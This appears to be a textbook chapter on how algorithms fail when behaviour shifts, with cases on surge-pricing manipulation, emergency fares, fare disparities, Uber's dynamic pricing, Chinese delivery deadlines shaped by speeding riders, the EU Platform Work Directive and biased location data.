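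The drivers said they were responding to low pay, and one claimed that Uber took 35–40% of the fare. Lyft said it would remove drivers who tampered with surge pricing, according to Youn's *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (2019). Uber replied that the practice was not widespread and that it had systems to prevent it elsewhere, but WJLA then found it in other cities, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Reportedly Tricking the App*. The evidence comes largely from drivers' own accounts, which do not show how often log-offs succeed or how much they cost passengers overall.

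This differs from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a measure that its designer chose, because here people profit by exploiting a measure that the system relies on. In both cases, the measure was reliable only under ordinary behaviour. Few logged-in drivers used to mean few available drivers, just as fast traffic on the simulated motorway used to mean short trips. Once drivers could earn more by lowering the number logged in, that number no longer showed how many were available.

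Uber could detect a log-off by continuing to count drivers who left the app a few minutes ago. But drivers also log off to go home, so counting them would make the app slower to react to a real shortage.

The drivers' log-offs resemble the protective technologies that Gürses and colleagues propose, which may correct a harm, expose it or shift it elsewhere. At the airport, the drivers shifted part of the harm from their low pay onto arriving passengers.

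### Surges in emergencies

A price increase will not have the same effect in a disaster as on a wet Friday evening, even if the app counts the same numbers of ride requests and available drivers. This is an example of concept shift. On the wet evening, some of the people requesting cars can wait or take a train, and drivers can come from other districts. In a disaster, passengers may be unable to wait, and drivers may be unwilling or unable to enter the area.

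Uber's prices doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to The Conversation. The company faced accusations of price gouging, and in July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its prices in emergencies (Snyder, 2014, *Emergency in New York?*). The three-year agreement required Uber to follow a state law from the late 1970s, when heating-oil prices were climbing (Fox Business, *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*). Uber also agreed to announce a similar national policy.

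Uber's cap is the highest price it charged in the previous 60 days after excluding the three highest prices, each from a different day, according to City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. If the highest multipliers on four separate days were 5, 4.5, 4 and 3.5, the cap would be 3.5. During a later snowstorm in New York City, Uber capped its cheaper UberX service at 3.5 and its more expensive Uber Black service at 2.8, according to Digital Trends.

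On Monday, 15 December 2014, a gunman held hostages in a café in Sydney's business district. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's fares rose to four times their usual level, according to The Next Web's *Uber apologizes for raising fares during the Sydney Siege* (2014). The minimum fare for leaving the district reached A$100, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber apologises for surge pricing during Sydney siege*. An Uber spokesperson told CNNMoney (2014) that surge pricing remained in place only to bring more drivers to the area. Uber backed down within an hour of its first message and offered refunds and free rides, according to The Conversation. Curran later wrote that not stopping the surge immediately was "the wrong decision", and that Uber was working on a global policy.

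The American emergency policy did not apply in Sydney, but a cap at the level used in the New York snowstorm would have made little difference, since reducing a multiplier from 4 to 3.5 cuts the fare by only an eighth. A cap based on recent prices still lets a company charge as much as it does on its busiest ordinary days, which can be a lot for somebody who has to leave. According to City A.M., the New York law covers events that lead to a state of emergency, but a siege might end before any government declares one.

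Uber's defence has some merit, because people trying to leave a dangerous area do need more cars. However, a company can pay drivers more without charging passengers more. If a trip normally costs $20, a driver who keeps three-quarters of a fourfold fare gets $60. To pay the driver the same amount while charging the passenger the normal $20, the company has to add $40. Uber's apology gives no figures for how many drivers came because of the surge, so the siege offers little evidence about how well the incentive works in an emergency.

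### Fares in Chicago's neighbourhoods

An app can charge some neighbourhoods more than others without having any data on race or income. *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020) describes a study of this by Aylin Caliskan and Akshat Pandey of George Washington University, who used trip records that ride-hailing companies must give the city of Chicago. They began with over 100 million trips, the earliest from November 2018, and had about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records.

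The records do not identify passengers, so Caliskan and Pandey compared census tracts, areas of about 1,200 to 8,000 people. They calculated the average fare per mile for trips that began or ended in each tract, then split the tracts into two groups at some threshold, such as 20% non-white residents. The effect size is:

d = (average fare below the threshold − average fare above it) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tracts' fares. A negative d means fares were higher in the tracts above the threshold. The researchers repeated this calculation for many thresholds and took a weighted average of the results.

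| Share of residents or homes in the tract | Effect size, pick-ups | Effect size, drop-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Residents below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| Residents over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Residents with at most a high-school education | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Homes worth less than the median | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Trips to tracts with more non-white residents therefore cost slightly more per mile, and the difference for age is about twice as large. If fares in the two groups of tracts follow bell curves of the same width, an effect size of −0.32 means that a random tract from the group with more non-white residents would have a higher fare than a random tract from the other group about 59% of the time.

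The results for education and house prices are less certain. Lu described an early version of the study, in which areas with less education and cheaper homes had higher fares. In the final version, those areas had lower fares, and the drop-off figures for both measures could be due to chance.

It is unclear why fares were higher in poorer and less white areas. Trips ending there took longer per mile, which would raise a fare based partly on time. Fares per mile are also higher for short trips when part of the fare is fixed. Those areas had fewer trips, so high demand alone would not explain a surge, but if drivers avoid an area, even a few requests can exceed the number of cars. Caliskan and Pandey could not test this because the city's data list completed trips but not requests or waiting drivers.

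Lu reported that both companies objected to the conclusions. Lyft said the study did not appear to account for factors such as the time of day and the purpose of the trip. Uber made a similar point and warned against treating correlation as causation. These are reasonable objections to a claim that the algorithm discriminates by race, but they matter less to residents, who pay the higher fare whatever the reason. Taxi fares per mile were not significantly associated with a tract's racial make-up, which suggests that geography alone does not explain the difference.

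The analysis excluded shared rides, which may have mattered more to poorer passengers. According to Vice, a Reuters analysis of Chicago's data found that shared fares had risen sharply while single fares had stayed stable. Most bookings for shared rides came from low-income neighbourhoods with mainly Black and Hispanic residents, and fewer people used them as fares rose. A study of single fares would not show this change.

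Ride-hailing may still be cheaper than taking a taxi. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago, most of them from 2023, and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with Uber or Lyft. The estimate was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15% of trips and clearly above it for 0.9%. For the other 84%, the difference was too small to judge, given the model's typical error of $5.35. The model may also be less accurate for taxi trips than for the ride-hailing trips it was trained on, which would be covariate shift. The comparison covers the city as a whole, so it doesn't show whether some neighbourhoods pay more than others.

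Liu and colleagues also analysed a 2021 survey of Chicago's drivers, with about 3,000 usable answers to most questions. Asian drivers reported the lowest typical wage, $12–13 an hour, and race was more strongly associated with wages than the other factors the researchers tested. Again, the data cannot show whether the differences in pay came from the algorithm, passengers' ratings, or where and when people drove.

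Passengers can also face discrimination that prices and waiting times do not show. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which drivers cancelled on passengers with Black-sounding names up to twice as often as on those with white-sounding names, while waits differed by seconds at most. Its own researchers simulated rides in Chicago and estimated that at least 3% of drivers must discriminate to produce such a gap in cancellations. If the app quickly finds another driver, a company that monitors only waiting times will not notice the cancellations.

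### Setting fares and pay separately

When Uber started in Britain, it kept 20% of each fare, and later 25%, and the driver got the rest. While the percentage stayed fixed, Uber's margin and the driver's pay both rose with the fare, so a higher margin per trip was a sign that drivers were also earning more per trip.

In early 2023 Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it throughout the country. The software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay independently. According to Binns and colleagues, both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

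Uber's margin is now the fare minus the driver's pay, so the company can increase it by charging riders more, paying drivers less, or both. Margin therefore no longer indicates how well drivers are doing, whether a larger margin at their expense is a mistake or the intended result.

Total benefit can stay the same while one party takes most of it, so the economic case for surge pricing does not show whether this change is good. In the earlier example, suppose the company could tell that the remaining 80 passengers would each pay $60, and charged them that while still paying drivers $22.50. In the table, the passengers' benefit is what they would have paid minus what they did pay, and drivers' pay is shown after subtracting the extra drivers' costs.

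| Pricing | Passengers | Drivers | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fare, $20 | $1,700 | $900 | $300 | $2,900 |
| Surge fare, $30 | $2,400 | $1,400 | $600 | $4,400 |
| Fare set at each passenger's limit, $60 | $0 | $1,400 | $3,000 | $4,400 |

An economist who looked only at the total would rate the last two equally. This is an extreme case. Binns and colleagues find that Uber keeps a larger share of more expensive fares, but they do not claim that it predicts the most each passenger would pay.

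### Drivers' pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues analysed over 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers requested their records from Uber under data protection law, with help from Worker Info Exchange, an organization that represents gig workers. The hourly pay figures below are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

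| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

The first row counts drivers as working whenever they are logged in and available, the definition that Britain's Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Hourly pay fell by 14% on that measure, but by only 3% on Uber's, which excludes waiting. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of working time for which Uber paid drivers, which fell from 60% to 53%. Based on these averages, longer waits account for about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

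Uber's share of the fare can be stable by one average and rising by another. Suppose it keeps 35%, 32%, 29%, 27% and 2% of five fares. The mean is 25%, but the median is 29%. Since dynamic pricing began, Uber has kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others. An average of percentages also gives every fare equal weight, whatever its size. If Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps 34% of the total.

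This helps explain how Uber's income per hour of driving could rise while its mean share stayed the same. Uber kept £8.47 per hour after paying the driver between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber's records did not include passengers' fares for the year in between. The first period includes the pandemic, and inflation may account for part of the 38% increase.

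Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Those who earned more afterwards tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Some drivers suspected that the app sent them less work after they refused a trip, but the study did not establish this.

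Drivers rely on experience to judge when and where to work, so a new pay system can be a distributional shift for them too. To measure this shift, Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new system is learnable.

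Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' old knowledge may no longer help them, but some of the study's other results are evidence against this. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had broken the old patterns, these models should have scored badly too. The score of −54 may partly reflect changes in how Uber recorded its data, since the meaning of at least one field changed in 2022 and again in 2023.

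In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognize the study's figures and that some of the study's claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average share had been stable for several years. The mean in the study supports the claim about Uber's average share. Uber calculates its share by subtracting passengers' discounts and third-party fees, which Binns and colleagues leave in.

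A more serious limitation is that other things changed at the same time. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. Passenger demand may also have changed, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their sample is also a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who signed up with Worker Info Exchange may have been more likely to have had problems with Uber. Comparing cities that switched at different times might separate the effect of pricing from that of new drivers, but Uber has not announced when each city switched.

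Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing British drivers the average share of their fares that it kept each week. Drivers cannot tell from a weekly average that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers what they paid. A Colorado law goes further by requiring companies to disclose the fare, distance and direction of a trip before the driver accepts it.

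## Delivery deadlines learned from riders who speed

Software sets a time limit for each food-delivery order in China. Riders who miss it lose pay, so many run red lights or ride against traffic. The software can then use their delivery times to learn later limits. Limits became much shorter between 2016 and 2019, but it is unclear how much this feedback loop contributed, because the companies' engineers refused to discuss the system with reporters.

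The fullest account is Lai Youxuan's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), an investigation for the Chinese magazine Renwu. Over about six months, the magazine spoke to some 30 riders, along with station managers, traffic police and sociologists. The riders worked for Meituan and Ele.me, which controlled almost 98% of the market according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

### How the software sets a time limit

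When a customer orders a meal, Meituan's software looks for a rider who is nearby and heading the right way, and usually sends out orders in batches of three or five. Five orders mean ten stops, and each pick-up has to come before its delivery, so there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences, close to the 110,000 a Meituan engineer gave in 2019. The software chooses one, and the rider gets directions and a deadline for each order.

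Setting a good deadline requires predicting how long the cooking, the ride and the lift will take. Meituan's engineers studied how fast riders get up and down buildings, but cooking times are harder to learn because the records of completed orders rarely show when the food was ready. One rider arrived to collect a stew, found that the restaurant had not started cooking it, and waited 40 minutes. The deadline stays the same when the food is late, so the rider has to make up the time on the road.

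The map can also be wrong. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculated her time limit from that route. A rider in Guizhou had a screenshot of a route that ran against the traffic for almost 2 kilometres. Another complained that the app showed 5 kilometres for a 7-kilometre trip. At 25 km/h, the legal limit for electric bikes since April 2019, the extra 2 kilometres take almost 5 minutes.

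### Shorter limits and penalties for lateness

A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing remembered the day in October 2019 when his shortest limit for 2 kilometres dropped from 32 minutes to 30. These are individual recollections, but Renwu also reports that the average delivery across the industry took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016, a figure repeated in Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). That figure supports the claim that time limits got shorter, but it cannot confirm the 22-minute cut the manager described, because it measures average delivery time, not the maximum allowed.

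Deliveries can get faster without riders taking more risks. In a September 2020 newspaper column, Huang Hao, an accounting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attributed the shorter deadlines mainly to machine learning that removed slack from each stage, and partly to the growing number of riders. When an area has more riders, the nearest one has a shorter distance to travel. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatching let four riders do the work of five.

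The penalties made it hard for riders to ignore a time limit they considered unreasonable. Full-time riders belonged to a delivery station and normally had to keep late orders to 3% or less. Otherwise, the whole station could earn less per order, and the worst tenth of stations in each region risked elimination at the end of the year. Part-time riders could lose half the fee for being one second late.

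Bonuses added to the pressure. One part-time rider described a weekly bonus of 220 yuan for completing 200 orders with at least 97% on time. A seventh late order among those 200 would lose the rider the whole bonus.

Late deliveries still cost riders money two years later. Legal Daily (2022) describes a part-time rider, He Tingting, who tried to obey the traffic rules. The app gave her 45 minutes to travel 5.9 kilometres to collect fried chicken and another 2.7 kilometres to deliver it. She had 5 minutes left when she reached the shop. Her bike could not legally exceed 25 km/h, so the delivery would have taken at least 6.5 minutes even on an empty road. She arrived 11 minutes late and lost 3.8 yuan of her 4.8-yuan fee.

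Deadlines that work on an ordinary day can also fail in bad weather, when orders increase and roads are slippery. During a storm, a Meituan rider in Hunan worked until half past two in the morning, carrying more than ten orders at once and falling several times. He earned less than usual that month because so many of the orders were late.

### What riders do to arrive on time

A rider in Shanghai told Renwu that he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about 5 minutes each time. Another estimated that he would complete half as many orders a day if he obeyed the rules. None of the riders Renwu interviewed had a bike that met the 25 km/h standard, and most of their bikes could reach about 40 km/h.

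Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm". Riders could not negotiate with the software, so they changed how they rode. Deliveries still arrived on time, and the platform's punctuality scores did not record how riders managed it.

Some riders also tapped "delivered" while they were still waiting for a lift. According to a Meituan rider in Gansu, this could cost a rider 500 yuan if the customer complained. Tapping early also makes a delivery look faster in the data than it was. Ele.me partly solved the problem by letting riders record that they had reached the building and were waiting to go up.

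### A limit that falls by 5% each round

Sun explained to Renwu how riders' speed could shorten future time limits. The platform records every order, and riders who fear penalties deliver faster, which adds more short delivery times to the data. An algorithm trained on those data then shortens the limits again.

Suppose riders always deliver in 95% of the allowed time, and the platform makes that time the next limit. A limit that starts at 40 minutes is then 40 × 0.95ⁿ minutes after n rounds. It falls to 38 minutes after one round, 36.1 after two and 23.9 after ten, without anyone at the company having to decide that 24 minutes is reasonable.

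In practice, the limit stops falling because riders cannot speed up every part of a delivery. If the kitchen and the lift take 15 minutes and the most reckless possible ride takes 10, any limit below 25 minutes would make every order late, and late orders would push the predictions back up. Riders may also quit before the limit gets that low. The platform could stop the fall much earlier by adding a margin. If it sets each limit 5.3% above the time riders last took, the limit stays at 40 minutes.

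Renwu's evidence is consistent with this loop but does not prove it. Shortening a limit from 60 minutes to 38 would take about nine rounds of 5% each, but the station manager remembered the cuts coming in a few notices from Meituan. This suggests that managers chose the new limits, perhaps after seeing what riders could achieve. Competition between two companies that both advertise speed could also have produced the same cuts.

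### Stable predictions and good predictions

For forecasts that change what they forecast, *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, defines the performative risk of a model as its average error under the conditions that the model itself creates:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's setting, in this case the time limit in minutes. D(θ) is the distribution of deliveries when riders work to that limit, Z is one of those deliveries, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E means the average.

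Suppose a lawful delivery takes 32 minutes on average, and riders given a limit of θ minutes, up to 40, average 12 + θ/2 minutes. Under a 40-minute limit they ride lawfully, but under a 30-minute limit they break traffic rules to average 27 minutes. Each time the platform retrains, it sets the limit to the average it has just observed. The limit falls from 40 to 32, then to 28, 26 and 25, and approaches 24. Under a 24-minute limit, riders average 24 minutes, so retraining no longer changes the limit.

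Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty function meets certain conditions and the world does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. In this example, shortening the limit by one minute makes riders half a minute faster, so each round halves the remaining gap to 24 minutes. In the 5% loop, riders speed up by almost a minute for each minute cut from the limit, and the only stable limit is zero.

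A performatively optimal model, which may differ from the stable one, has the lowest performative risk of all, counting the changes it causes. Suppose tight limits also make delivery times more erratic, because riders who rush have more crashes, and let the variance of the times be 60 − θ. With squared error as the penalty, the risk is:

PR(θ) = (12 − θ/2)² + 60 − θ

The first term is the squared gap between the limit and the average delivery time. The rest is the variation that no single limit can predict.

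| Limit (minutes) | Average delivery (minutes) | Minutes saved by breaking rules | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 36 |
| 26 | 25 | 7 | 35 |
| 32 | 28 | 4 | 44 |
| 40 | 32 | 0 | 84 |

The stable limit is 24 minutes, but the optimal one is 26. A platform that tried 26 would see an average of 25, and retraining would move the limit back towards 24. The difference is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

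The optimal limit is best only at predicting delivery times. The 40-minute limit has the worst score in the table because riders beat it by 8 minutes on average, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't push them into breaking rules. The platform would favour it only if its objective included the danger. If each minute saved by breaking rules adds h points to the risk, the best limit rises to 26 + h minutes, and reaches 40 when h is 14. Somebody has to set h by deciding how much the danger matters, because more delivery data would not provide it.

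Changing how the platform retrains does not solve this either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of learning algorithms converges to performative stability, provided that an algorithm's total disadvantage against the best fixed model in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Stability is therefore easy to reach and weak evidence that a system is working well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists methods that retrain in smaller steps and others that protect underrepresented groups. If the platform in the example moved only halfway to each new average, the limit would fall more slowly but still end up at 24. The group protections guard against inaccurate predictions, so they would not help riders whose predicted times are accurate only because they speed.

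A platform could instead give the customer a forecast and the rider a longer limit. In the example, a 32-minute forecast would be accurate on average, and riders could meet a 40-minute limit without speeding. Meituan already showed customers and riders different times, but this did not relieve the pressure on riders. One rider discovered during an argument with a customer that the customer's app showed a time 10 minutes earlier than his own deadline, so customers complained about orders that were not yet late.

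### What the accident figures measure

Renwu's accident figures come from the traffic police. In Shanghai, a food-delivery rider was killed or injured every 2.5 days on average in the first half of 2017. Chengdu police recorded 196 accidents and 155 deaths and injuries over seven months of 2018, or about five casualties a week.

Later counts for Shanghai combine food riders with parcel couriers. HKU's *Food Delivery Platform* attributes the 2019 accidents to food riders alone, but Legal Daily states that the count includes couriers. Huanqiu's 2020 figures run to 28 December.

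| Period in Shanghai | Accidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 117 | 9 | 134 |
| First half of 2019 | 325 | 5 | Not given |
| 2020, to 28 December | 423 | 7 | 347 |

Accidents fell by about a third between the last two counts, from 1.8 a day (325 in half a year) to 1.2 a day (423 in almost a full year). Lockdowns may explain some of the fall. Legal Daily cites the same two counts as evidence that accidents kept increasing. The 2017 count may not be comparable with the others, because it includes one death for every 13 accidents, compared with one for every 65 in early 2019. Police may have begun to record more minor accidents.

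None of these figures is an accident rate. Deliveries were growing quickly, and Meituan alone handled 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019, so accidents could have increased even if each delivery had become safer. Counts of traffic violations are even harder to interpret because they also depend on enforcement. Huanqiu reports that violations by food riders in Shenzhen rose more than elevenfold in 2020, but the rise followed a police crackdown.

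*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites a German study, by the Technical University of Dresden, in which delivery riders averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, but about five in their first year on the job. Inexperience is the obvious explanation, though riders who crash often may also be more likely to quit. The figures do not show how much deadlines contributed, and they may not apply to China.

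Sun told Renwu that shorter delivery times were the most important reason for the rise in accidents. Her interviews make this plausible, because riders described why they broke the rules. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare accidents per order before and after a change in delivery time limits, or between cities with different limits.

### Who gets hurt and who pays

Individual cases show that pedestrians can be harmed, but not how often. In February 2018, an Ele.me rider speeding in a bicycle lane hit Li Mouqiu, a founder of emergency departments at two Shanghai hospitals. Li died a month later. A Meituan rider on his first day hit another pedestrian, Lin Wei, and broke Lin's leg. The rider's delivery station had not yet insured him, and offered to help persuade him to pay Lin's medical bills in instalments. The station paid only after Lin's employer contacted a senior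 person at Meituan.

Careful riders were not safe either. One rider who insisted that he had never run a red light broke his ankle when a van hit him. While he was recovering, the system deleted his account because he had not worked enough, which also erased the record he needed to claim on his accident insurance.

Because map errors affect particular routes, a time limit can be accurate on average across a city and still be too short for every delivery to a hospital on the far side of a divided road. If most riders reach the hospital by riding against traffic, their times make the limit look achievable, and anyone who takes the legal detour looks slow. According to the Guizhou rider, the fee also depended on the calculated distance and time, so a route that was too short on the map reduced his pay.

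### What changed in China

Meituan apologized the day after Renwu's article appeared. It promised riders 8 more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and extra time in hazardous weather (Caixin Global, 2020). Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another 5 or 10 minutes. Chuang (2020), which published an English translation of the investigation, notes that critics saw the button as a way to shift the company's responsibility to customers. Riders pointed out that Meituan still gave unrealistic directions.

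In the earlier example, raising the stable limit once from 24 minutes to 32 would have little lasting effect, because riders would then average 28 minutes and retraining would bring the limit back down. If the platform instead added 8 minutes every time it retrained, the limit would rise from 24 to 32, then 36, then 38, and eventually settle at 40. Two years after Meituan's promise, Legal Daily was still reporting time limits based on riders travelling against the traffic.

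Other measures targeted the riders' behaviour rather than the deadlines. Meituan told The Nation, for *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, that it provided safety training, required insurance and used technology such as smart headsets. No Meituan rider who spoke to Renwu had received a headset. The company also made riders stop at random times and send a photograph of themselves in uniform and helmet within 5 minutes, or risk a fine of 300 to 1,000 yuan. Some riders passed the check with an old picture of somebody else. During the pandemic, one rider passed by covering his mouth with his hand instead of a mask. Another failed because he had not had time to change his rain-soaked mask.

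Police in Shanghai's Pudong district introduced numbered vests and a penalty card with 36 points. Riders lost 12 points for riding without a vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against traffic. Renwu's reporters counted riders on one avenue and found that over 70% wore the vest during the day, when more police were present, but far fewer did after dark. Some riders wore the vest but still broke traffic rules, since they lost fewer points for doing so.

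The Chinese government also addressed the algorithms directly, and the Carnegie Endowment traces how the outcry over riders influenced its early rules. In July 2021 the market regulator and six other bodies told platforms to relax delivery time limits and stop using the strictest algorithm to assess riders, and recommended a middle value instead. This would help if platforms had been setting limits by their fastest riders, but the platform in the example used the average throughout, and a middle value also falls when most riders speed.

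National rules on recommendation algorithms, in effect since March 2022, require companies that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that govern orders, working hours and penalties. In November 2024 the internet regulator and three other agencies began a campaign against abuses such as cutting delivery times until lateness, traffic violations and accidents rose. The Shanghai counts end in 2020, so they cannot show whether any of these measures reduced injuries.

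### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps, including delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules on automated management require platforms to:

- inform workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them;
- ensure human oversight, and let workers contest significant decisions and have a person review them;
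- leave decisions to dismiss workers to people;
- assess the effects of their systems on data protection;
- inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system.

According to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025), the directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work.

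Article 12, the most relevant to deadlines, requires platforms to evaluate the accident risks of their automated systems and forbids them to use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. The directive does not set a minimum delivery time, so a court or labour inspector would have to decide whether a deadline was too short.

Article 12 protects only people in an employment relationship, and platforms usually treat riders as self-employed. The directive therefore presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. If an app manages a rider in practice, that counts for more than a contract that calls the rider independent, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies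 only from that date.

That was also the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met it: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

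Some national laws may also weaken existing protections. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive to reduce workers' rights in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

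## Location data that leaves people out

Many services estimate where people are, and what they need, from the phones of people who use particular apps. A neighbourhood with few users can look like one with little need, and may get fewer bikes, road repairs or health services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials relied on phone data of this kind. A check against voting records showed that the data missed more of the visitors at polling places with many older or non-white voters. Allocating supplies based on those data would have given the places with the most older and non-white voters 37% less than their share.

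### How missing people become missing demand

Coverage is the share of people or visits that a dataset records. Low coverage does little harm if it is the same everywhere. If an app records 2% of the visitors to every park, the city can multiply each count by 50. Coverage bias arises when the share varies from place to place.

Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, and everybody makes one trip a day. If 40% of residents use a location app in the first district and 10% in the second, the app records 4,000 trips in the first and 1,000 in the second. A planner who divides 100 bike stands in proportion to recorded trips gives 80 to the first district and 20 to the second, although their needs are identical.

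Censored demand is a related problem, in which the data include only the demand that the service met. Suppose 12 people want a bike from a station between eight and nine each morning, but the station has only 5 bikes. The operator records 5 trips, its software forecasts 5 for the next day, and the station again gets 5 bikes. Seven people go without every morning, yet the forecast always matches the records. A correct forecast of 12 would appear to be wrong by 7 when compared with those records.

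Retraining does not help, because the forecast of 5 is stable in the same way that the 24-minute delivery limit was. Training the software for its worst-served group would not help either, because the recorded error at this station is zero. That method is more relevant to pedestrian detectors.

The operator could still estimate how many riders are missing from its data. If the 5 bikes are always gone by 8.25, about 12 people an hour are arriving. It could also put 20 bikes there for a week and count the trips. Neither method works in a neighbourhood that has no station.

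### Pokémon Go's inherited map

Pokémon Go players collect supplies at PokéStops and battle at gyms. Niantic, the developer, took many of these locations from its earlier game, Ingress, whose players had submitted local landmarks. Others came from an online database of historical markers, according to openDemocracy.

A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the Ingress players as mostly male and tech-savvy. About 11% of them got their access codes from friends, according to Boing Boing (2016), which helped the game spread among people who already knew one another. In segregated cities, those people often live in similar neighbourhoods. The map may have suited Ingress players, since they had chosen the places themselves, but Niantic then used it for a game with a much wider audience, which was a distributional shift in users.

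The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Pokémon Go racially biased?* reports that researchers at the Urban Institute, a think tank in Washington, counted an average of 55 Pokémon Go locations in majority-white neighbourhoods and 19 in majority-black ones. KQED reported a smaller gap in Alameda County, California, with 34 locations in majority-white neighbourhoods and 25 elsewhere. The Miami Herald's *There are fewer Pokemon Go locations in black neighborhoods, but why?* adds that some players in small towns and rural areas found no PokéStops.

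These averages do not show how much of the gap came from the choices of Ingress players. Landmarks cluster in city centres and shopping districts, so residential neighbourhoods would have fewer PokéStops whoever chose the sites. Whatever the cause, players who live near many PokéStops can play without spending anything, while others have to travel, buy supplies in the app or do without.

Colley, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2019), in *The Geography of Pokémon GO*, surveyed 375 players in five countries and analysed the distribution of game elements. They found that the game favoured cities and neighbourhoods with smaller minority populations, and suggest that it may have changed where people went on a large scale. If so, a developer that placed new locations wherever players already gathered would reinforce the existing uneven distribution.

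Overdorf and colleagues report that Niantic had difficulty correcting the imbalance by processing its data differently, and they argue that a fix may have to go beyond the input data. One obstacle is that giving rural landmarks more weight does not help a village that has none on the map. Players could submit new landmarks, but the places that most need them have the fewest players.

### Boston's pothole app

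Boston anticipated a similar problem with Street Bump, an app that uses a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record where a car hits a bump. According to the White House's *Big Data* (2014), the developers realized before launch that poor and elderly residents were less likely to own a smartphone or install the app. Relying on volunteers could therefore have sent repair crews mainly to wealthier neighbourhoods. The city first gave the app to its road inspectors, who serve all parts of Boston equally, and the public added data later.

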